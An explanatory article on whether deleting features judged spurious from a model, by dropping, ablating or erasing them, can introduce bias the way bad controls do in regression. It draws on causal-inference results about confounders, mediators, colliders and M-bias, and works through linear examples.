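# When Removing Features Judged Spurious from a Model Introduces Bias

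## What it means to remove a feature judged spurious

Machine-learning models often learn patterns that predict the right answer in their training data but have little to do with the task. A spurious feature here is one that predicts the label in the training data but that an overseer thinks should not influence the answer. Overseers can now find the quantities inside a model that respond to such a feature and delete them, usually to make the model fairer or more reliable on new data.

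Predicting a person's occupation from a short biography is a common test case. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. Then they removed first names and swapped "he" and "she", changing nothing else. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the type of classifier. For instance, some female rappers were classified as models until their pronouns were changed to male ones. Pronouns don't determine a person's occupation, so most people would say the classifier should ignore them.

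Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made a harsher version of the test by training only on male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this data, so a classifier can get every example right from gender alone. They trained one on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it was mostly detecting gender.

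### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. A feature is a quantity the model computes that responds to some property of the input. It is often a direction in the space of activations, and the feature is more active the further the activations extend along it. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several concepts that people would consider unrelated (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

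A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations in more readable units. It expresses an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how active feature $i$ is on this input, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the standard recipe, training shrinks the squared size of the error and also the sum of the $f_i$. The second pressure keeps most features at zero on any one input, though the full stock is large: Marks and colleagues gave their Pythia autoencoders 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. A person then names a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output words it makes more likely. In the profession classifier, some features promoted female-associated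 language in biographies of women.

It is easy to trust a feature's name too much. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the thing inside the network, from its content, what it represents. An overseer who calls something "the gender feature" is judging its content, but deletion acts on the vehicle and also removes anything else encoded in the same direction. The name also rests on correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a good description of an SAE feature predicts when the feature will be active, but this does not establish its causal role. The error term $\epsilon(x)$ has no labels, so an overseer who deletes every feature labelled "gender" may leave some gender information there.

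Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict one chosen property from a model's activations. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations. If it predicts gender well, gender is decodable from that layer, but the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. If the output doesn't change, the result is still ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

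One reason to delete a feature rather than collect better data is that better data often do not exist. If every professor in the labelled examples is male and every nurse is female, no statistic computed from those examples can distinguish a classifier that uses profession from one that uses gender. A person has to make that distinction, based on their idea of what the task is. Marks and colleagues argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the features behind a classifier's answers and deletes those that look irrelevant. Other people delete features for fairness, to keep a protected attribute out of a decision, or for privacy, to share a model's internal representations without revealing facts about the people in the data.

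### Dropping, ablating and erasing

Dropping a feature means removing it and then refitting the model, or just its final layer. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this by deleting names and gendered pronouns from the biographies and training new classifiers on the remaining text.

Ablating a feature means setting it to a constant, such as zero or its average value, without changing the model's weights. Marks and colleagues zeroed the features they had judged irrelevant.

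Erasing a concept means transforming a representation so that a classifier can no longer predict the concept from it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) does this for linear classifiers by giving every group the same average representation. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Causal diagrams and what it means to control for a variable

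Statisticians have long faced a related problem when deciding which variables to hold fixed as they estimate the effect of one thing on another. They reason about it with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Most of this reasoning relies on three small patterns of arrows.

In the common-cause pattern, one variable affects two others. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe a toy population in which half the people exercise, and exercise prevents both excess weight and heart disease. Among people who don't exercise, a third are overweight and a third have heart disease, independently of each other. The chance of heart disease is 1/6 in the whole population but 1/3 among overweight people, because only people who don't exercise are overweight. Making everyone overweight would leave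 the rate at 1/6. Exercise is a confounder here because it makes weight and heart disease correlate although neither affects the other.

Controlling for a variable, or adjusting for it, means comparing only cases that share its value, or adding it to a regression to try to make the same comparison. Controlling for exercise in the toy population removes the misleading correlation. For example, among people who don't exercise, heart disease is equally common at every weight.

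In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. The middle variable is called a mediator. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women, yet four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. On one plausible reading, gender influenced which department people applied to, and the department influenced their chances of admission. Controlling for department then isolates how admissions committees treated applicants, but it also hides whatever steered women towards the more competitive departments. Hardt and Recht stress that this could include discrimination, for example if some departments were known to treat women badly.

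In the common-effect pattern, two variables both affect a third, called a collider. Suppose two diseases each strike one person in ten, independently of each other, and a hospital admits exactly those who have at least one of them. About 53% of the hospital's patients have the first disease, but only 10% of its patients with the second disease also have the first. Looking only at hospital patients amounts to controlling for admission, and this adjustment introduces an error by creating a correlation between the diseases that doesn't exist in the general population.

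### Three things called bias

In this literature, "bias" refers to different failures, and removing a feature can reduce one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

In causal inference, bias is an error in an estimated effect that more data will not remove. In Hardt and Recht's toy population, 1/3 of overweight people have heart disease, and the rate among the rest works out to 2/15. A naive comparison therefore suggests that being overweight raises the rate by 20 percentage points, though its true effect is zero.

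In work on robustness, the term instead refers to an error that appears when the data shift. The classifier trained on male professors and female nurses could look faultless as long as new data followed the same pattern. On the balanced set, its accuracy for the worst-served of the four groups was 24.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

In fairness research, "bias" mostly means unequal errors across groups. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in their test data and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of all the surgeons but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would have started from a pool with a smaller share of women than the real one.

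In practice, a model can have one of these failures without another. De-Arteaga and colleagues found occupations in which their neural network gave weight to the word "women" but made about equally many errors for both genders. The meaning from causal inference differs most from the others, because a profession classifier predicts a label and doesn't estimate a causal effect. Applying a theorem about biased effect estimates to a classifier's errors therefore requires a further argument that connects the two.

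A removal backfires if it leaves the model more biased in one of these ways, more reliant on unwanted cues, or less accurate for some group than before. A removal that only partly reduces bias has not necessarily backfired. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns and retrained their classifiers, the gaps between men and women shrank and overall accuracy hardly changed. Sizeable gaps remained in some occupations, but the errors were less unequal than before. It is harder to tell whether the classifiers relied more on other gender cues. The retrained neural network gave more attention weight to the word "women" than its predecessor had, which looks like one gender cue replacing another, but attention weights track causal importance only weakly.

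The effect of removing a feature can also depend on what happens afterwards. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model, computes for the same kind of biography. The typical gap between men and women in how often their profession was correctly recognised fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

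Some of the harm from removing an unwanted attribute is unavoidable when the attribute is associated with the right answer. He and colleagues studied hiding the presence of a chest tube in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have one. They proved that, given such an association, hiding the attribute from every linear classifier across the whole population either removes the linear signal for the diagnosis or leaves the tube detectable among patients who share a diagnosis.

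Removing a feature can discard useful signal. The hospital example suggests a less obvious danger, which is that a sensible-looking adjustment can create an error that was not there before. Like an analyst who picks a control variable because it seems relevant, an overseer who deletes a feature because it seems irrelevant is judging a causal structure they cannot fully see. Controlling for the wrong variable can bias a regression, which raises the question of whether deleting the wrong feature can bias a model.

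## What causal inference proves about choosing controls

Statisticians can say exactly which controls can bias a regression if they know the causal diagram and have chosen which effect to estimate. Their results concern the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y, which is the change in Y that would follow if someone set X from outside and left everything else to run as usual. The notation $P(y \mid do(x))$ means the distribution of Y after such an intervention. It can differ from $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution among cases that happen to have $X = x$, as it did for weight and heart disease in Hardt and Recht's toy population.

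Controlling for a variable Z, or for a set of variables, means estimating the effect with the formula

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

The analyst finds the distribution of Y among cases with $X = x$ at each value of Z, then averages the results, weighting each value of Z by how common it is in the whole population. An adjustment set is a set of controls for which this average gives the true effect. In a linear model, the adjusted effect is the coefficient on X in a regression of Y on X and Z.

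### Open and closed paths

Whether a set of controls works depends on the paths between X and Y in the diagram. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point, that visits no variable twice. On a causal path, every arrow points forward from X towards Y. Any other path is non-causal, and whatever association it carries is misleading. A path carries association only if it is open at every variable between its two ends, and there are two rules for checking this:

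- Where the variable is the middle of a chain or a common cause, the path is open unless the analyst controls for that variable.
- Where the variable is a collider, with both neighbouring arrows pointing into it, the path is closed unless the analyst controls for the collider or for one of its descendants, meaning anything it affects directly or indirectly.

Take the path $X \leftarrow U_1 \rightarrow Z \leftarrow U_2 \rightarrow Y$. With no controls, it is open at $U_1$ and $U_2$ but closed at the collider Z, so it transmits no association between X and Y. Controlling for Z opens the path, and controlling for $U_1$ as well closes it again. A variable can therefore be harmful in one regression and harmless in another that has more controls. If every path between X and Y is closed, the two are statistically independent among cases that share the same values of the controls.

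### The back-door criterion and the adjustment criterion

In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl turned these rules into a test for sets of controls, called the back-door criterion. A set passes if it contains no descendant of X and closes every path that starts with an arrow into X. Every set that passes is an adjustment set.

*On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) shows with a medical example that the back-door criterion is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose X is a drug, Y is its outcome and Z is long-term alcohol abuse, and nobody knows whether the drinking or the drug came first. If the drinking came first, it damaged the liver and affected both the reaction to the drug and the outcome, so the analyst should control for it. If it came afterwards, it had no time to affect the outcome. In that case Z is a descendant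 of X and fails the criterion, but controlling for it still gives the right answer, because Z adds no information about Y once X is known. The analyst can therefore control for drinking without knowing which came first.

Their adjustment criterion removes the unnecessary strictness. For a single treatment, it has two conditions:

1. The controls include no variable that lies on a causal path from X to Y, other than X itself, and no descendant of such a variable.
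2. The controls close every non-causal path from X to Y.

In *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016) call the variables that the first condition rules out the forbidden set. Including any of them is unsafe, whatever other controls are used. The set contains every mediator and everything that a mediator affects. It also contains everything that Y affects, because Y is at the end of each causal path.

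The criterion is sound, meaning that if a set of controls meets both conditions, the formula gives the true effect in every model that fits the diagram. It is also complete, meaning that the formula gives a wrong answer in at least one such model if the set fails either condition. Shpitser later revised the original wording, and Perković and colleagues published the proofs for the revised version. However, a set that fails can still cause little or no bias in a particular dataset, and how much to expect depends on the strengths of the arrows.

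### Good controls

In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) apply the criteria to a catalogue of small diagrams. Models 1 to 6 show good controls. In the simplest, Z is a common cause of X and Y, and leaving Z out produces what econometricians call omitted-variable bias.

A variable can be a good control without being a common cause of X and Y. In model 2, a hidden variable U affects Y directly and affects X only through Z. In model 3, U affects X directly and affects Y only through Z. Controlling for Z closes the path through U in both models, even though U is unmeasured. Models 4 to 6 repeat the patterns of models 1 to 3, but with confounding between X and a mediator, which distorts the estimated effect of X on Y in the same way.

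Other controls don't affect bias but change the precision of the estimate. Controlling for a variable that affects only Y usually makes the estimate more precise because it explains some of the variation in Y. Controlling for a variable that affects only X can make the estimate less precise because it removes variation in X that the regression could have used.

Textbooks often recommend controlling for variables that were fixed before the treatment and warn against controlling for variables the treatment could have changed. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for a pre-treatment variable can introduce bias, and that some post-treatment variables are harmless controls. For example, controlling for a variable that the treatment affects doesn't introduce bias if that variable has no further connection to the outcome.

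### Bad controls that come after the treatment

The most familiar bad control is a mediator (model 11). If X affects Y only through Z, comparing cases with equal Z hides the entire effect, and the coefficient on X drops to zero.

Controlling for a descendant of the mediator (model 12) hides part of the effect. The descendant acts as a noisy measurement of the mediator, so cases that match on it partly match on the mediator too. How much of the effect is hidden depends on how noisy the measurement is. Suppose all variables have unit variance and each arrow has a loading of 0.7, meaning that raising a cause by one standard deviation raises its effect by 0.7 standard deviations. The formula in Cinelli and colleagues then gives a coefficient of 0.33, while the true effect is 0.49.

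Controlling for a post-treatment collider (model 16) creates a false association. The collider, Z, is affected by both X and a hidden variable that also affects Y. The standard example is the birth-weight paradox. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking, birth defects and malnutrition all lower birth weight. If a low-weight baby's mother didn't smoke, its low weight must have another cause, which may be deadlier than smoking. Comparing babies of equal weight can therefore make smoking look protective when it isn't.

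Controlling for an effect of the outcome (model 18) can bias the estimate even though that variable lies on no path between X and Y. Y is a collider between X and the unmeasured causes of Y, and controlling for something Y affects partly opens that collider. Historians may have run into this with data on the height of men in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, where average height seemed to fall while childhood nutrition improved. Many of the records come from soldiers, and shorter men were probably more likely to enlist because they had worse prospects in civilian work. Using only soldiers' records therefore amounts to controlling for enlistment. In a linear model where the true effect of nutrition on height is 0.5 and the effect of height on the control is 0.7, the estimate shrinks to 0.29. If the true effect is zero, there is no bias, so a test for whether any effect exists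 remains valid.

### Bias amplification

Controlling only for variables fixed before the treatment avoids all of these mistakes, but it still allows two kinds of bad control, one of which makes existing confounding worse.

In model 10, a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, and Z affects only X. No available control closes the path through U, so the estimate is biased whatever the analyst does. Controlling for Z increases that bias. Let X have a loading of 0.8 on Z and 0.4 on U, let Y have a loading of 0.4 on U, and let X have no effect on Y. Without the control, the coefficient on X is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, all of it bias. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives the bias after controlling for Z by dividing by $1 - c^2$, where c is the loading of X on Z:

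$$\frac{0.16}{1 - 0.8^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.36} \approx 0.44.$$

The reason is that Z accounts for 64% of the variance in X, and this variation is harmless because it is unrelated to U. Comparing cases with equal Z removes it, so U's share of the variance in X rises from 16% to 44%.

This kind of variable is hard to recognise from data because it correlates with X, with Y, and with Y among cases that share the same X, as a confounder would. Pearl notes that when U is hidden and X is continuous, every dataset that fits this diagram also fits a diagram in which Z affects Y directly. Telling the two diagrams apart requires knowledge of how Z works.

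Controlling for a real confounder can also amplify bias if the confounder affects X strongly and Y weakly. This removes the confounding it causes but magnifies the bias from U. With the numbers above, Pearl's condition implies that controlling for Z reduces the total bias only if the direct effect of Z on Y is larger than about 0.36. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) makes the same point about variables weakly associated with the outcome. Both works argue against the once-common advice to choose controls because they predict the treatment well. The result is clearest in linear models. In non-linear models, Pearl found cases where controlling for such a variable reduces bias and others where it introduces bias where there was none.

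### M-bias

The other harmful pre-treatment control is a collider between two hidden causes (model 7). The path $X \leftarrow U_1 \rightarrow Z \leftarrow U_2 \rightarrow Y$ forms an M when the hidden causes are drawn at the top. Suppose a researcher asks whether one person's civic engagement increases another's, and studies only pairs of friends. If each person's altruism affects both their engagement and their chance of forming the friendship, studying only friends opens a path between the two people's engagement.

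The size of the error follows from three correlations. Suppose that X and Y have no effect on each other, all variables have unit variance, and every loading is 0.7. X and Y are then uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ with Z. The coefficient on X after controlling for Z is

$$\frac{\sigma_{xy} - \sigma_{xz}\sigma_{yz}}{1 - \sigma_{xz}^2} = \frac{0 - 0.49 \times 0.49}{1 - 0.49^2} \approx -0.32,$$

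where each $\sigma$ is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The regression was right before the analyst added Z. Afterwards it shows a moderately strong negative effect that doesn't exist. The sign is negative because, among cases with the same Z, a high value of $U_1$ has to go with a low value of $U_2$, so a high X tends to go with a low Y.

With loadings of 0.3, the same calculation gives about −0.01, which few researchers would notice. The loadings in the larger example are also close to their maximum. If two independent causes of Z have equal loadings, neither loading can exceed about 0.71, and at 0.7 the two causes already explain 98% of the variance in Z.

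### The dispute over how much M-bias matters

Many statisticians recommend controlling for every measured variable that precedes the treatment. Donald Rubin, a leading advocate, called leaving some of them out "non-scientific ad hockery". Pearl and others objected that this advice ignores M-bias, and the two sides then debated how large M-bias is in practice.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, defend the habit of controlling. They call M-bias a "higher order bias", because it is roughly a product of four loadings, while ordinary confounding is a product of two. Products of more numbers below one are smaller. Greenland's *Quantifying biases in causal models* (2003) had reached a similar ranking. He found that controlling for a common effect of the treatment and the outcome often does as much damage as ordinary confounding, while other collider biases tend to be much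 smaller. The linear formulas in Cinelli and colleagues produce the same ordering when X has no effect on Y:

| Mistake | Error with loadings of 0.3 | Error with loadings of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Not controlling for a common cause of X and Y | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Controlling for a common effect of X and Y | −0.10 | −0.96 |
| Controlling for a common effect of X and a hidden cause of Y | −0.03 | −0.67 |
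| Controlling for the middle of an M | −0.01 | −0.32 |

Ding and Miratrix also doubt that exact M-shaped diagrams are common, because the two hidden causes have to be independent and Z must not affect X or Y. Their main example comes from an exchange between Rubin and Pearl about smoking and lung cancer. Pearl had suggested that seat-belt use might be a collider, because attitudes to social norms affect both smoking and seat-belt use, while attitudes to health and safety affect both seat-belt use and cancer risk. But income and family background probably shape both attitudes, and people who care about their health are less likely to smoke. Both complications add ordinary confounding, which controlling for seat-belt use partly removes.

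Even weak correlations or direct effects can make controlling for Z reduce bias. If the hidden causes have a correlation of 0.2 and every loading is also 0.2, controlling for Z leaves 71% of the original bias. If the causes are independent but Z affects both X and Y directly, again with every loading at 0.2, controlling for Z reduces the absolute bias from 0.056 to 0.0017. Ding and Miratrix conclude that controlling for all pre-treatment variables is reasonable except in extreme cases.

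In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Pearl (2015) accepted Ding and Miratrix's algebra but not their conclusion. He compared the bias that controlling introduces in an exact M with the confounding an analyst would be trying to remove. His formula gives a ratio of about 20–30% when the relevant correlations are 0.2 to 0.3, and about 69–92% when they are 0.6 to 0.7. His printed percentages are higher, up to 137%, apparently because he squared a single loading where his formula squares a product of two. The corrected figures still support his claim that the biases can be comparable when correlations are strong.

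Pearl's second objection was that Ding and Miratrix had mostly examined positive correlations, for which M-bias and confounding partly cancel. With other combinations of signs, the two reinforce each other, and controlling for Z increases the bias. Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, agreed that this can happen, but pointed out that it requires two hidden causes that rise and fall together to push Z in opposite directions, which is unusual. Even then, they found that controlling for Z raises the bias by less than a fifth when all the correlations are 0.2.

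Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, computed the bias for millions of combinations of positive and negative loadings to try to settle the matter. In M-shaped diagrams with correlated hidden causes, controlling for Z changed the absolute bias by less than 0.05 in 81% of combinations, increased it by at least that much in 13%, and reduced it by at least that much in 6%, which favours Pearl. When Z also affected X and Y and the hidden causes were independent, controlling helped in 62.5% of combinations and hurt in 5%, which favours Ding and Miratrix. In the most general diagram, where the hidden causes were correlated and Z affected X and Y, controlling helped in half the combinations and hurt in under a tenth, but the average harm when it hurt was about ten times the average benefit when it helped.

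These percentages are shares of points on a grid of possible loadings, so they don't measure how often M-bias occurs in real data. Thoemmes recommends thinking through the diagram, and reports that he and his colleagues once spent many hours doing so for a study of chronic pain and depression, but in the end controlled for every pre-treatment variable.

For yes-or-no variables, even the direction of collider bias can be hard to guess. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) adapts a classic version of the hospital example, in which the two diseases are diabetes and gallbladder inflammation and each can only raise the chance of admission. Gallbladder inflammation affects 3% of people, whether or not they have diabetes. In one set of hospital records, it affects 4.9% of diabetic patients and 3.3% of the others. In another set, the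 rates are 5.4% and 5.7%, which reverses the association. The direction depends on whether having both diseases multiplies the chance of admission by more or less than the product of their separate multipliers.

Judging by these calculations, M-bias is usually a minor concern in fields where correlations are modest. Both sides agree that it can be large when variables almost determine one another, which Ding and Miratrix consider rare in the social sciences. It is unclear whether their reassurance extends to a neural network, because the input normally determines its activations.

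### What the theorems assume

All of these results require someone to supply a causal diagram. Data can rule out some diagrams, but often several remain. Perković and colleagues extend the adjustment criterion to diagrams in which the direction of some arrows is unknown, to identify controls that are valid for every remaining possibility. Sometimes no set of controls is valid for all of them, such as when the data can't show whether X affects Y or Y affects X.

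Adjustment also depends on which cases are in the data. The adjustment formula uses the outcome rate at every combination of treatment and control values. In Hardt and Recht's toy population, nobody who exercises is overweight, so no amount of data from it would show how often overweight exercisers develop heart disease. Perković and colleagues also assume that no hidden process has selected the cases, which the soldiers' height records would violate.

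Even a complete diagram doesn't guarantee that an adjustment set exists. Suppose a hidden variable confounds X and Y, and X affects Y only through a mediator that the hidden variable doesn't touch. No set of controls gives the right answer, but Shpitser and colleagues point to the front-door formula, which uses the mediator to recover the effect from the same data. When no exact method is available, the criterion doesn't rank the biased options. Controlling for one of two confounders can increase the bias if their biases had been cancelling out.

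Finally, the analyst has to specify which effect to estimate, because a variable can be a good control for one effect and a bad control for another. Perković and colleagues warn against reading every coefficient in a regression table the same way. Suppose Z affects Y both directly and through X, and there is no other confounding. In a regression of Y on X and Z, the coefficient on X gives the total effect of X, but the coefficient on Z gives only the part of Z's effect that doesn't go through X.

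In the Berkeley admissions data, an analyst estimating the total effect of gender on admission must not control for department. To estimate the direct effect, which excludes any influence of gender on where people apply, the analyst has to hold department fixed. But if some unrecorded qualification affected both department choice and admission, department would be a collider between gender and that qualification, and controlling for it would bias the estimate of the direct effect too.

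## Dropping, ablating and erasing a feature compared with controlling for a variable

A bad control biases a regression estimate because it is included in the regression. Deleting a feature looks like the opposite, since the overseer is removing something from the model.

Removing information can sometimes reduce bias. Shi, Veitch and Blei (2020), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*, consider estimating the effect of sleeping pills on lung disease from hospital records with thousands of variables. Some of these, such as conditions that lung disease causes, are bad controls. The paper's method compares records from several hospitals to learn a representation that leaves out the bad controls but keeps the information needed to adjust for confounding. The guarantee that this works assumes that the records contain no mediators.

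Whether deleting a feature can repeat the mistake of a bad control depends on how the feature is deleted. No established theory matches dropping, ablating and erasing to causal mistakes. The uncited results in the rest of this comparison are derived from standard regression algebra and hold exactly only for linear models.

### One linear model and three removals

Suppose a company trains a model to predict employees' performance ratings from their job applications. The model has two features: A is how much relevant experience the applicant describes, and S is how self-assured the writing sounds. Both have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.6, and the ratings follow

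$$Y = 1.0A + 0.5S + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is unrelated to A and S. With enough data, a least-squares fit finds the weights 1.0 and 0.5. An overseer then decides that tone should not influence the prediction.

If the overseer drops S and refits, the new weight on A is the slope of Y on A alone:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = 1.0 + 0.5 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3.$$

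Under the omitted-variable formula, dropping one of two features changes the weight on the remaining feature by the dropped feature's weight times the slope from regressing the dropped feature on the remaining one. The weight stays the same only if the dropped feature had no weight or was uncorrelated with the other. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, derives the same expression by multiplying the coefficients along each open path between two variables and adding the products.

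If the overseer ablates S by setting it to its mean, the weight on A stays at 1.0, because nothing refits it.

Erasing S takes two steps. The overseer regresses A on S and keeps only the residual, $\tilde{A} = A - 0.6S$, which is uncorrelated with S and has variance $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. Refitting on the residual gives a weight of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{A},Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{A})} = \frac{1.0 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0}{0.64} = 1.0.$$

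The match with the original weight follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. In a least-squares regression with several variables, the coefficient on one variable equals the slope from regressing the outcome on the part of that variable that the others can't linearly predict. Residualising A on S and refitting therefore gives A the same coefficient as adding S to the regression, so in this sense erasing S is equivalent to controlling for it.

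Ablating S also keeps it as a control, though for a different reason. The model learned its weight on A while S was in the regression, and the overseer set S to a constant only afterwards. Only dropping removes S from the fit. Ablating and erasing therefore risk keeping a bad control, while dropping risks leaving out a control that the model needed.

Equal weights don't mean equal predictions, as the table shows. Its last column leaves out the noise, which no model can predict.

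| Model | Prediction | Change when S rises by 1 and A stays fixed | Covariance with S | Mean squared error beyond the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $A + 0.5S$ | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0 |
| S dropped, model refitted | $1.3A$ | 0 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| S ablated | $A$ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| S erased, model refitted | $A - 0.6S$ | −0.6 | 0 | 1.21 |

The erased model is the only one whose predictions are uncorrelated with tone, but tone still affects them. Of two applicants with the same experience, it gives the more self-assured one a lower score. Self-assured applicants have more experience on average, so the model can equalize the two groups' average scores only by penalizing self-assurance.

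He and colleagues observed such a penalty in their chest X-rays. They measured accuracy by how often a classifier scores a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one, where guessing would give 0.5. After they erased the presence of a chest tube with LEACE, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs that doctors had treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones. The accuracy of a small neural network trained on the same erased data fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form that linear classifiers couldn't use.

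The choice between dropping and ablating depends partly on whether the correlation between A and S will last. If the correlation in new data is $\rho$, the dropped model, $1.3A$, has an error of $0.34 - 0.3\rho$ beyond the noise, while the ablated model's error stays at 0.25. Dropping predicts better as long as the correlation is above 0.3. If it falls to zero, the dropped model's error more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.34, because the model still gives extra weight to experience, which is no longer correlated with self-assurance.

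### The same numbers under two causal diagrams

We have not yet specified why experience and self-assurance correlate. Suppose first that S is a confounder. Self-assured people seek out more demanding jobs and so gain more experience, and they also earn higher ratings for other reasons. The effect of experience on ratings is then 1.0, and ablating or erasing S preserves it. Dropping S gives 1.3, because the model attributes 0.3 of self-assurance's influence to experience. Although the overseer has removed tone from the features, the model now rewards experience partly because it suggests self-assurance.

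Now suppose that S is a mediator, so that experience makes people self-assured and self-assurance raises their ratings. One more unit of experience raises the rating by 1.0 directly and by $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ through self-assurance. Dropping S gives the total effect of 1.3, while ablating or erasing S discards 0.3 of it, or 23%. This is the mistake of controlling for a mediator, which the adjustment criterion rules out for total effects.

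An overseer might still prefer 1.0 in the second case if they think the model should reflect only the direct effect of experience, the part that doesn't pass through self-assurance. But 1.0 is the direct effect only if no hidden variable affects both self-assurance and ratings, the same condition that applied to department choice in the Berkeley data.

No amount of data on A, S and Y can show which diagram is right, because both produce the same correlations. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) describes mediation and confounding as statistically identical and distinguishable only on conceptual grounds. *Causal inference*, a teaching page, illustrates the problem with four datasets by McGowan and colleagues (2024). In each, the slope of the outcome on the exposure is 1, and a third variable has a correlation of 0.7 with the exposure. When that variable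 is a confounder, adding it to the regression changes the slope to 0.50, which is correct. In the other three datasets, the original slope was correct, and adding the variable changes it to 0.55 for a collider, 0.88 for M-bias and 0 for a mediator.

An overseer who inspects features faces the same difficulty. The overseer can tell from the activations that a tone feature correlates with an experience feature and that both influence the output, but has to know something about people and jobs to tell whether self-assurance leads people to gain experience or results from it.

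### Erasing a common effect

Ablating and erasing can also give a feature a role that makes no sense without the deleted one. Let A be an applicant's ability, which the model has to predict, and let B be family connections, which are independent of ability. Both help people get jobs at prestigious employers, so the prestige of the last employer is

$$S = A + B + e,$$

where A, B and the noise e are independent and each has variance one. Prestige is a collider. An overseer might reasonably want to delete it, since it partly reflects connections.

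Start with a representation that contains B and S but has no direct measure of ability. The variance of S is 3 and its covariance with B is 1, so regressing S out of B leaves $\tilde{B} = B - S/3$. This residual has variance 2/3 and a covariance of −1/3 with ability. Refitting therefore gives connections a weight of

$$\frac{-1/3}{2/3} = -0.5,$$

even though connections are unrelated to ability. The reason is that among people from equally prestigious employers, those with good connections needed less ability to get there.

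The original model had the same weight of −0.5 on connections, but there it was useful. It subtracted the part of prestige that came from connections, so the prediction, $0.5S - 0.5B$, simplified to $0.5(A + e)$ and didn't depend on connections. Ablating S removes the prestige term but keeps the correction for connections. The prediction becomes $-0.5B$, which is unrelated to ability and has a larger squared error than giving everyone the average score (1.25 compared with 1).

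If the model also measures ability perfectly, it doesn't need connections or prestige and gives both zero weight, so ablating prestige changes nothing. Erasing prestige also gives connections no weight of their own, but it still replaces A with $A - S/3$, so the model marks down applicants from prestigious employers, just as the erased model above marked down self-assured ones.

The weight on connections is therefore nonzero only when the representation captures ability imperfectly. If its measure of ability contains noise with variance v, the weight is $-v/(1 + 2v)$. This is about −0.08 when v is 0.1 and −0.33 when v is 1, and it approaches −0.5 as v grows. A network's internal features are unlikely to measure something like ability without error.

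The next table uses a measure $A^*$ with as much noise as signal (v = 1). In its third column, prestige depends on connections, as it would among real applicants.

| Model | Prediction of ability | Change when connections rise by 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(A^* + S - B)/3$ | 0 | 0.33 |
| S dropped, model refitted | $A^*/2$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| S ablated | $(A^* - B)/3$ | −0.33 | 0.67 |
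| S erased, model refitted | $(A^* - B)/3$ | −0.33 | 0.67 |

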